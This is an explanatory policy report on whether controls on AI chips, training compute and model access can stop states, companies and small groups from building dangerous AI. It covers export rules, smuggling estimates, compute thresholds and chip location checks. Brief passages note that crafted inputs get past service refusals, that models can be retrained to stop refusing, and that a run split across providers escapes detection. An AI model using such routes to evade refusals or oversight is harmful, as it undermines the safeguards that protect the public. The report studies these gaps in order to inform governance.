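# Can controls on computing power and AI models stop many actors from building dangerous AI?

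## The routes to a dangerous AI system and what each one requires

An AI model gets its abilities from training, a long computation in which software adjusts billions of numbers until the model does its task well. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, as well as data, technical know-how and people who can manage the work. Governments and researchers have proposed controls on these inputs and on finished models, and some are now in place. The controls are meant to prevent most people, or everyone, from having AI that could cause mass harm.

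Stopping most would-be builders may not be enough. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present a draft treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a long halt to frontier AI development. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China also paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, they expect the next closest actor to catch up, probably within a couple of years.

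Suppose that ten actors each try to build a dangerous system, and that controls stop any one of them with 90% probability. If the ten outcomes are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. Raising the reliability to 99% gives about 90%. (Real outcomes are not independent. One rule on chip sales can hold back a dozen actors at once, and one leaked model can supply a dozen at once.)

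Controls might stop every capable actor from building a dangerous AI system, or they might only delay them. A control stops an actor if it leaves the actor without a workable route for as long as the control lasts. It only delays an actor that later builds the system despite the control, because the actor's resources have grown or because the system has become cheaper to build.

Scher and colleagues believe their treaty would be technically sufficient if states adopted it now, but they concede that the political will is missing and that technical advances could weaken the treaty. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues are more guarded in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*. They think controlling computing power is promising for some purposes, but they expect it to become less effective as chips and methods improve, and they warn that intrusive versions could infringe civil liberties and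 entrench authoritarian regimes. Someone who expects the controls to become ineffective quickly and gives those harms heavy weight could reasonably conclude that the controls are not worth having.

### What goes into a model

Compute means the computing power used to train or run an AI system. Researchers measure the compute used in a training run in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. They measure stocks of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a common data-centre chip) with the same computing power. Building an AI system also requires data, algorithmic insights and skilled people. Algorithmic insights are techniques or know-how that improve AI systems or make them cheaper to build, such as a network design or a way of preparing data. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research.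 Regulators mostly target chips because they are physical goods from a handful of suppliers, while data, methods and models are easy to copy.

Computing hardware also accounts for most of the cost of developing frontier models. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that, excluding employee equity, hardware makes up 60–74% of the cost of the models it covers, research staff 22–33% and energy 2–7%.

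The inputs can partly replace one another. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, reports that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used most of its 2024 research compute for research and experiments and the smaller part for final training runs. A follower who already knows which recipe works can skip many of those experiments. Conversely, using more compute without the recipe can produce disappointing results. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, trained on more data than any earlier model, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked its competitors' algorithmic improvements.

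Training builds a model from data and produces a file of model weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can modify the model or run it, which is called inference. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open-weight models (those that anyone may download) take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

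### What counts as dangerous, and how much compute it takes

In this report, a dangerous AI system is one that could cause mass harm, could be modified to do so, or could substantially help to build one that does. This deliberately broad definition follows Barnett's. It includes a model that only speeds up AI research, if its successors would be catastrophic. It also includes a harmless model that someone else could make harmful, so a developer can't tell whether its model is dangerous from its behavior at release alone.

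Nobody knows how much compute it takes to train such a system. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they would rather limit capabilities than FLOP, but that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Proposals therefore differ on the training compute threshold, the number of FLOP above which a run must be reported, approved or stopped. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international rules. Four specify a level above which they would ban training. One sets it at 10^24 FLOP, another at 10^25 and two at 10^27. The other four leave the number open. The highest limit is a thousand times the lowest, and who could train a dangerous system depends on which is closer to right, as the arithmetic below shows.

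Compute thresholds are also poorly suited to specialised models. Heim and colleagues note that AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, outperformed humans at its task despite being trained with fewer than 10^23 operations. AlphaFold 2 is not itself a concern, but a dangerous biological model could require a similar amount of computation, and a threshold low enough to catch it would also catch many harmless models.

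### Measuring a training run

The size of a run follows from four quantities:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the number of operations per second a chip can do under ideal conditions. Utilisation is the share of that peak the chip achieves in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other.

The largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave outside monitored facilities is 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At 40% utilisation, the cluster performs 16 × 989 trillion × 0.4, or about 6.3 × 10^15 operations a second. Over a year, which is about 31.6 million seconds, it performs roughly 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

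How long a training run takes depends on the assumed arithmetic precision and chip utilisation. The University of Tübingen's *H100* specifications list a peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit arithmetic, but only with "sparsity", a mode that exploits zeros in the data. Without it, the peak is 989 trillion. Coarser 8-bit arithmetic is twice as fast. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, which makes the same 16 chips 2.5 times as fast as in the example, so they reach 10^24 FLOP in two years instead of five. Even a one-year run is long by industry standards. Epoch AI suggests, on economic grounds, that runs longer than about nine months are a poor use of resources, although an actor with no other way to get a model might accept one.

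Epoch AI estimates the training compute of real models from their size and dataset, where developers disclose them, or from the chips used and the length of the run. When it has neither, it infers compute from test scores. For models with known compute, these inferences were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The largest run that Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4's, which it estimates at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The times and chip numbers below come from applying the example's assumptions to the published figures.

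| Run or limit | FLOP | Time on 16 H100s | H100s needed to finish in a year | Source of FLOP figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | under 10^23 | under 6 months | under 8 | Heim and colleagues |
| Proposed ban on new training | 10^24 | 5 years | 80 | Scher and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10^24 | 15 years | 240 | Scher and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 105 years | 1,700 | Epoch AI |
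| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 190 years | 3,000 | Epoch AI |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 2,500 years | 40,000 | Epoch AI |

Epoch AI separately estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, $490 million and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, but warns that xAI's public statements are often vague. Putting those hours and 5 × 10^26 FLOP into the formula gives a utilisation of about 57%. That is rather high, so one or both numbers may be somewhat off, but no plausible error is large enough to explain a 2,500-fold gap.

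The formula leaves out everything before the final run, including failed experiments. It also leaves out memory and the links between chips, which determine whether a cluster can handle a particular model. The cluster looks far more capable when it only has to run a model. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to hold a one-terabyte set of weights. Half a million dollars of hardware can therefore run one of today's largest open-weight models, even though it would need millennia to train Grok 4.

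### Four routes

An actor who wants a dangerous system can train one from scratch, obtain a copy of someone else's, distil or modify an existing model, or use one through a paid service.

| Route | What the actor needs | Controls that aim at it |
|---|---|---|
| Train from scratch | Many chips, data, algorithmic insights, skilled people | Limits on chip sales, training compute thresholds, detection of large runs, secrecy about research |
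| Obtain a copy | The weights, and a few chips to run them | Security against theft, limits on publishing weights |
| Distil or modify | An existing model's weights or outputs, suitable data, some skill, moderate compute | Limits on access to weights and outputs, limits on further training |
| Use a paid service | Money and an account | Identity checks, refusals, monitoring by the provider |

Every route except training from scratch requires that somebody has already trained a capable model, which is why Barnett concentrates on training, as do Scher and colleagues. If nobody trains a dangerous system, or one that others could make dangerous, there is nothing to steal, modify or rent. Once such a system exists, governments would also have to monitor inference, on clusters thousands of times smaller than those used for training. Training from scratch doesn't require owning chips. OpenAI and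 Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use, and Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could check the identity of customers who rent on a large scale.

A copy of a model can come from a public download, a hacked server or a disloyal employee. Using it requires no training data, because the original developer has already trained the model. Copies are also hard to account for. Barnett notes that ordinary training spreads many instances of the weights across different chips and saves numerous intermediate versions, and that no method exists for proving to an outsider that all of them are gone.

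Modifying a model means training it further, for instance to add a skill or to stop it from refusing harmful requests. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, so the actor may not need the stronger model's weights. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. Many already had open weights, and they accept that nobody can now prevent people from running those. Their proposed treaty would instead ban using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further.

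That limit is hard to reconcile with their allowance of 16 unmonitored chips. Such a cluster would reach 10^23 FLOP in about 73 days on their own assumptions about speed, or in six months on the slower assumptions of the worked example. Having so few chips does much to prevent prohibited training of new models, since a run would take years. It does very little to prevent prohibited changes to existing models, so enforcement there would have to rely on sales records, informants and people's willingness to obey.

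With a paid service, the user sends requests and receives answers while the weights stay with the provider. This is the easiest route to start on, and also the easiest to cut off, because the provider can refuse a request, keep records and close the account. But refusals are unreliable. In 2025 Scher and colleagues judged it relatively easy to craft inputs that get past them. The controls also depend on the provider wanting to apply them.

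### Who could take them

The leading companies have every input. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers covered, used about 615,000. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. The largest data centre in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s and could repeat the Grok 4 training run in about ten days at 40% utilisation. Frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI expects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Several of those models will come from the same developer, but the number of organisations able to train at that scale is unlikely to stay small.

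A major state, currently the United States or China, can draw on its domestic companies and could use its intelligence services to steal what it lacks. Scher and colleagues doubt that large secret state-run AI facilities exist yet, but worry that governments will build them as they realize what is at stake. A domestic regulator can't stop its own government if that government is determined to go ahead, so controls on a major state depend mainly on other states.

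Smaller states vary widely, but a rich one could afford the 40,000 H100s needed to train a model like Grok 4 in one year. At the 2025 price, the chips would cost around $1.25 billion, before buildings and power. Getting them delivered and recruiting people who know how to use them would be harder. Most AI chips are in American data centres, though Barnett notes that the absolute number in smaller countries is growing fast.

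Training a frontier model from scratch is far beyond the means of a small group, such as a start-up, a criminal organisation or a terrorist cell. But a well-funded group with a few competent engineers could cross the 10^24 threshold in a year with eighty H100s, which cost about $2.5 million. The obstacle for such a group may be knowing what to do with the chips. Copying or modifying an existing model takes much less money and skill.

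Individuals rarely own more than 16 H100s, and most own none. They depend on paid services, rented chips and model weights that others have released. That could change if the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. In the extreme case Barnett considers, someone could train a dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card. He thinks controls based on compute would probably become infeasible at that point.

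## Controlling who gets AI chips

Governments have put more effort into controlling chips than into controlling any other input to AI. The argument for doing so comes from a 2024 report by Girish Sastry and eighteen co-authors, which Heim and colleagues summarise. Chips are harder to copy than data or methods. They are also easy to count, and manufacturers publish how fast each one runs. Large clusters are easy to notice because they use so much power. Some of the difficult steps in making a chip depend on a single company.

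The main real-world test of this argument is the restrictions the United States has placed on chip sales to China since October 2022.

### The supply chain

Chipmaking depends on lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones. Withholding them makes it hard for a country to produce its own chips, but doesn't affect chips already in use. Machines already delivered keep working as long as somebody maintains them, so the Match Act, a bill before the US Congress, would also require toolmakers to get American permission to service restricted machines in China. These controls cost the toolmakers money. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that ASML expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China.

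An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. South Korean companies make most of it. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that American hardware controls focused on processors until December 2024, when the government extended them to high-bandwidth memory.

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of Nvidia's processors and joins them with memory into single units, a step called packaging. Neither TSMC nor ASML is American, but US export law reaches both through the "foreign direct product rule", which covers products made abroad if the maker used certain American technology, software or equipment. The December 2024 version covers listed chipmaking tools that contain even one American-designed or American-made circuit, and regulators presume that all the listed tools do. The rule gives the US government some control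 over chips that never enter the United States, as long as its allies tolerate this.

Server makers such as Super Micro then install the chips, usually eight to a server, and sell the servers to data centres, often through distributors. This adds many more companies to watch, any of which can pass the servers on. Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to certify how they use them and to accept inspections. But GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have* reports that local salespeople, who have an interest in making the sale, often carry out the inspections.

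The last link is the cloud company, which rents out time on chips. A customer can rent chips in another country, so a rule about shipments may not affect the customer. In The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026), the investor Stephen Wu gives the example of a customer in Shenzhen logging in to chips in Malaysia that comply fully with the rules.

A regulator therefore faces a trade-off. It has only a handful of companies to watch near the start of the chain, but it can't tell at that point which of the eventual users will be dangerous. To look at individual users, it has to act near the end of the chain, where there are thousands of them. Heim and colleagues suggest avoiding this trade-off by exporting a kind of chip that doesn't exist yet. Each chip could form fast connections with only a small number of others, so the chips would work for ordinary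 purposes but not for large training runs.

### Four years of export controls

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which is in charge of the controls, issued the original restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment on 7 October 2022, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). They stopped Nvidia from selling its A100 and H100 chips to China. Because the restrictions depended partly on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, Nvidia could comply by selling the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections.

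A year later the Bureau replaced that criterion with "performance density", which relates a chip's computing performance to its size. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* adds that the Bureau extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, to stop China from buying through intermediaries. Nvidia responded with another compliant chip, the H20.

In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for some countries than for others. It also put export controls on some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and in December it said it would let Nvidia sell the H200, a more capable chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review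 Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced the formal change in January, under which officials would judge licence applications case by case instead of presuming they should be denied. The conditions in the Federal Register include a cap on shipments of a given product to China and Macau, at half the volume shipped to American users.

These reversals make the results hard to judge, because the United States has never applied one strict policy long enough for anyone to see what it would achieve.

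### The rule of November 2026

A new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, took effect on 19 November 2026. Its main provision, on rented computing power, requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know that it gives, or will give, companies from certain countries access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" (total processing performance). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) lists the countries as China, Russia, Iran and 19 others under American arms embargoes. The rule also covers companies from Macau and any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of these places.

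TPP stands for total processing performance, a rating that the Bureau gives to each chip:

TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate rate × bit length

The rate is in trillions of operations per second. A multiply-accumulate is a multiplication followed by an addition, so it counts as two operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. For an H100 working on 16-bit numbers, TPP is 989 times 16, or roughly 15,800. The rating is the same for 8-bit numbers, because the chip is twice as fast at half the bit length. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips.

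The limit of 12 million works out at 758 H100s. Newer chips reach it sooner: 334 of Nvidia's B200s are enough, or five of the racks in which Nvidia sells them 72 at a time. At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s running for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) could perform

758 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a little less than DeepSeek-V3 took. The same cluster would need more than two years to match GPT-4's training run and about 53 years to match Grok 4's. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the limit "notably low", and it is less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule let each customer receive in a year without a licence. But a cluster just under the limit would reach 10^24 FLOP, the lowest threshold among the proposed international bans, in 39 days. The limit makes sense as a way to keep Chinese companies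 from renting enough computing power to train a frontier model, but it would not stop anyone from training a dangerous model if 10^24 FLOP were enough.

The limit applies to a single site or to "linked data centers" that share work, so splitting the chips between connected buildings doesn't avoid it. Exporters must obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, including whether Chinese or other restricted owners control any of them. If the data centre can't or won't provide this information, the exporter must resolve the matter before selling, or the Bureau will presume that the exporter knew about the prohibited use.

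Even after chips are sold, a data centre needs authorisation to start using them to provide restricted access (National Law Review, 2026). Data centres that were already doing so before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose which products an online shop displays, is exempt.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their purpose, because American officials see a high risk of diversion there. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports, so an American cloud company in Malaysia can avoid the wait for a licence that its Malaysian competitors face. Chip designers also face new restrictions. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) predicts immediate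 disruption for some designers in Israel, whose companies cannot qualify as "authorized".

Finally, the rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights.

The Bureau's legal power to do all this is uncertain. It used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export rules. It also supported a bill that would have given it authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale's lawyers conclude that the legal basis for parts of the new rule is unclear. The Bureau now maintains, to the surprise of many companies, that its 2023 rule already required a licence where a restricted company used more than half of a data centre's computing power.

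The rule's strictness will depend on the licences. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) points out that the Bureau has not explained how it will decide applications, or what happens to a data centre that has applied but still has no licence when the 90 days run out. The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips there have not left the country.

### Smuggled chips and licensed chips

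Prosecutors have documented some large diversions. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced the results of Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation into a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips and related goods. According to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025), one businessman and his company pleaded guilty, and the authorities arrested two more men. On the day of the department's announcement, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China.

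In the larger Super Micro case, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the company and two other people in March 2026. They allege, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*, that a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, that $510 million worth of these went on to China, and that the defendants deceived auditors about where the machines were. In a separate case, Taiwanese authorities accuse nine people of arranging illegal exports of 130 Nvidia B300 servers, 74 of which reached China.

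On 23 November 2026, the US Commerce Department added Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and six linked companies to its trade blacklist, the Entity List. The United States had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. The company and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures relayed by HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*. How much of that went to China, if any, is not public. Megaspeed says it complies with American export controls, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

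Experts disagree about how much the blacklisting will achieve. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls, thinks it will have almost no effect on Megaspeed's access to Nvidia processors, because the department left out a provision covering goods made abroad. But according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, another rule already covers advanced processors wherever they are made, and officials will now presume that Megaspeed's licence applications should be denied. The department blacklisted Megaspeed about two years after the investigation began and more than a year after Nvidia had stopped selling to the company.

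Court cases cover only the smuggling that investigators find. A Plebe's Site's *Chip Smuggling* (2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, and that these chips might make up a third of the country's computing power. If so, smuggling increased China's computing power by half. Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* gives a higher Epoch AI figure of about two million chips for 2024 and 2025 together. The research firm SemiAnalysis puts the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of hardware. Tom's Hardware converts this to between 1.5 and 2.1 million chips, assuming the chips use all the power. The number would be lower if SemiAnalysis included cooling and other equipment.

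Nvidia considers chip smuggling negligible. In Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, a spokesperson says that diversion came to less than half of one percent "in recent court cases". That figure covers only detected smuggling, and the estimates suggest that most smuggling goes undetected. The American cases above involve $670 million worth of hardware. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 per H100, that would buy about 21,000 chips, less than a tenth of Epoch AI's lowest estimate. Private researchers have traced more. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* describes a report by C4ADS, an American non-profit that searches trade and procurement records. Shell companies were the largest of the three routes it identified. Purchases by Chinese research institutions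 were a small part of the trade, at 56 chips worth $1.7 million in a sample covering about six months. The true total is still very uncertain.

The American government has also approved sales on a similar scale. Between December 2025 and May 2026, it licensed the sale of 879,000 H200s and comparable AMD chips to Chinese companies, out of the 3.4 million they had requested. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* takes these figures from a congressional committee. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so the licences covered more than a thousand times the November rule's threshold for computing power.

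Few of those chips seem to have reached China. A Commerce Department official told Congress in July that deliveries had begun but were very few, and Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s there. Beijing is also reportedly reluctant to let its companies buy them. The licences are therefore a poor guide to what China received in those months, and Epoch AI's smuggling estimate doesn't cover them because it stops at the end of 2025. The licences do show that the American government was willing to let China buy about as much as smugglers may have supplied by then.

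### China's own chips

Export controls would matter less if China could make enough good chips itself. In July 2025, Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* cited the most specific output figure, a forecast that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would make about 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B processors that year. American companies planned to deploy more than 14 million AI processors over the same period. The Chinese figure is a rough guide at best, because it assumed that production would stay at the previous year's level and covers only one product.

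Other evidence points to a shortage. In a December 2025 letter, the House Select Committee on China (2025) argues that controls on equipment and memory have kept SMIC and the memory maker CXMT from producing the parts for advanced AI chips at scale. It cites a newspaper report that the Chinese government was rationing SMIC's capacity to give Huawei priority. The committee favours strict controls and wrote the letter to oppose H200 sales. According to The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*, its chairman attributed Huawei's recent gains to chips obtained illegally through shell companies. He expected Huawei's next generation of chips to be worse because the company would have to rely on Chinese factories.

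However, Huawei now says its next AI chip will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, nine months ahead of schedule. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued that restrictions encourage Chinese companies to develop competitive alternatives. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but his argument is plausible. Chip controls give Chinese customers a reason to buy from Huawei, while controls on chipmaking equipment limit how much Huawei can supply. If the equipment controls fail, the chip controls could leave the United States with a stronger competitor and less influence over it.

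### Checking where a chip is

Inspectors can't visit every server, so some researchers want the chips to help prove where they are. Modern Nvidia processors can identify themselves cryptographically. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends a message to the chip, and the chip returns a signed reply. The server measures how long this takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far the chip can be from the server.

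Suppose a chip is meant to be in Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a message from Singapore to Shenzhen and back needs at least 17 milliseconds. If the chip's signed reply arrives within five milliseconds, the chip can't be in Shenzhen. A slow reply proves much less, because the network might be congested. But if a chip repeatedly fails to show that it is nearby, officials have a reason to go and look.

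The method does not reveal a chip's exact position or the data it processes, and it seems to be cheap. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimate that the software update might cost under a million dollars. The method would also need 100 to 500 landmark servers at around $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Their colleague Erich Grunewald says that researchers have already demonstrated the method on H100s.

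The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require some form of location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. It isn't law yet, but in early December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with the Match Act and the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Eastland notes that Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century, so the Chip Security Act's chances of becoming law look good.

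Industry groups opposed the Chip Security Act. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, argued in March 2026 that the bill's requirements were untested and might not be feasible. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could comply. Nvidia has not confirmed his account. In September the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, found that signal checks were the cheapest of the available options, which include inspections and sworn statements by companies.

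The commercial objection is more persuasive than the technical one. Foreign customers may not trust hardware that reports its location to the American government, and they could turn to Huawei instead. Chinese authorities have already raised questions about the security of Nvidia's chips, and the company has had to deny that they contain "kill switches". Location checks don't require a kill switch, but without one officials couldn't turn off a smuggled chip they discovered. Foster plans to propose a stricter system next year that would require an advanced chip to confirm it has a valid licence before it connects. That would make chips much harder to divert, but it would also give whoever issues the licences a great deal of power over other countries' computing.

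Nvidia is introducing some tracking without waiting for the law to require it. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that some overseas cloud providers will now have to use Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies their chips' identity and location. The software covers more than 100,000 processors, a small fraction of the tens of millions that Nvidia says are in service in approved countries.

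### Did the controls slow anyone down?

The developers of the best Chinese models seem to have had access to good hardware. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, analysed the published weights of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and two other Chinese companies, and found what he takes to be traces of training on Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China. Fernholz cautions that this doesn't show that the companies broke the law or used only Nvidia hardware. The chips may have been in data centres abroad. Their location hardly matters for judging the controls, which were meant to prevent Chinese companies from training on such chips anywhere.

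Still, getting some advanced chips doesn't mean getting enough of them. The House committee puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75%. Chinese companies sought permission to buy 3.4 million H200-class chips in six months, more than twice the upper end of Epoch AI's estimate for all chips smuggled by the end of 2025. They may have asked for more than they needed because they expected to get less, but they probably wouldn't have asked if other sources had met their needs. Training on Chinese chips can also take more time and more engineers.

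The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers by making computing power scarcer and more expensive, but they have not prevented those developers from training highly capable models. The length of the delay is harder to estimate, because nobody can observe what the developers would have built with unlimited chips and because the restrictions changed so often. The November 2026 rule closes the most important legal gap, but it has not been in force long enough to have a measurable effect.

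Export controls are less likely to stop small groups, because they depend on where a buyer is based, and a group in France or the United States can buy chips legally. It could pass 10^24 FLOP in a year with eighty H100s, about a tenth of the November limit, which would not apply to it anyway. Even a group in China would need only a tiny fraction of the chips that smugglers bring in. If the 74 servers in the Taiwanese case held eight chips each, they contained nearly 600 B300s, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP within a month. Losing one shipment in a thousand to smugglers could therefore be enough to supply a small group, even though it would make little difference to a contest between states.

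A stricter regime could control chips at the factory. TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, so a government that controlled its output could decide who receives new ones, and small groups would find it much harder to get them. The United States has not tried this. Such a regime would not affect the millions of chips already in private hands, though starting it sooner would leave fewer unregistered chips to find. It would also put universities and small businesses under the same suspicion as smugglers.

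## Detecting large training runs, in one place or scattered

A government could know where every AI chip is and still not know what its owner uses it for. The same chips can train a prohibited model, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather. To enforce a limit on training, an authority has to detect large runs, preferably before they finish.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits this task in two. The authority has to check that developers' declarations are true and describe permitted work, and also that they are complete. A developer could hide an extra job in a data centre the authority knows about, or hide the whole data centre. A cheater will choose whatever the authority is least likely to notice, so even excellent checks on declared runs achieve little if nobody can find hidden chips.

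### Thresholds in law

The simplest way to learn about a training run is to make the developer report it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and poses a systemic risk. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B are above this threshold, and DeepSeek-V3 is below it.

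In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above a set size. It also required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s doing 16-bit arithmetic. That limit was so high that a cluster just below it, running at 40% utilisation, could reach the European threshold in three days. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025. Britain relies on voluntary agreements under which its AI Security Institute tests models before release.

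*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that all three systems rely on developers' own figures. None has an independent technical way to check those figures or to find unreported runs.

Even an accurate FLOP figure is an imperfect sign of danger, because it can understate a model's capabilities. Ansari lists four loopholes that Pistillo and Villalobos identified. A developer can improve an existing model with a training run below the threshold, transfer abilities from a larger model through distillation, enlarge a model after its initial training, or let the finished model use more compute on each answer.

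A fixed threshold also becomes less accurate over time. It covers more ordinary models as developers use more compute, and it may miss dangerous models as better methods reduce the compute they need. Ansari reports a proposal to raise the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP, which would exclude more ordinary models but make dangerous ones easier to miss. The main argument for keeping compute thresholds is that developers know the size of a run before it starts, but not what the model will be able to do.

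### Signs that a run is under way

An authority has several sources of information besides what developers tell it. Ansari rates 20 hardware-related mechanisms by how close they are to use, and Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, three technical and three based on people. The table combines their assessments.

| Method | What the authority observes | What it can infer | Readiness |
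|---|---|---|---|
| Developer reports | Declared FLOP | Whether the run is above a threshold | In use |
| Cloud customer records | Customer's identity, chip type, chip-hours | The most training the customer could have done there | Records exist, identity checks need coordination |
| Power use and satellite images | Electricity, heat | That a large computing site exists and is busy | Ready for rough detection |
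| Inspections | Chips and equipment on site | Whether the site matches its declaration | Ready |
| Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | What staff report or reveal | Undeclared runs or sites | Ready, effectiveness uncertain |
| Devices around the chips | Power draw, data passing between chips | Whether the declared job explains the activity | Needs research |
| Functions on the chips | Operations performed, software loaded | What the chip ran and for how long | Needs research |

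Cloud providers already keep most of the records they would need to detect large training runs, because they use them for billing. At 40% utilisation, a training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about seven million H100-hours. A provider could issue a warning when a customer reached half of that, without looking at the customer's code or data. But a customer who divided the work equally among five providers would use only 1.4 million hours at each, and none would issue a warning. Providers would have to share their records to detect this, and those records would still not cover organisations that own their chips.

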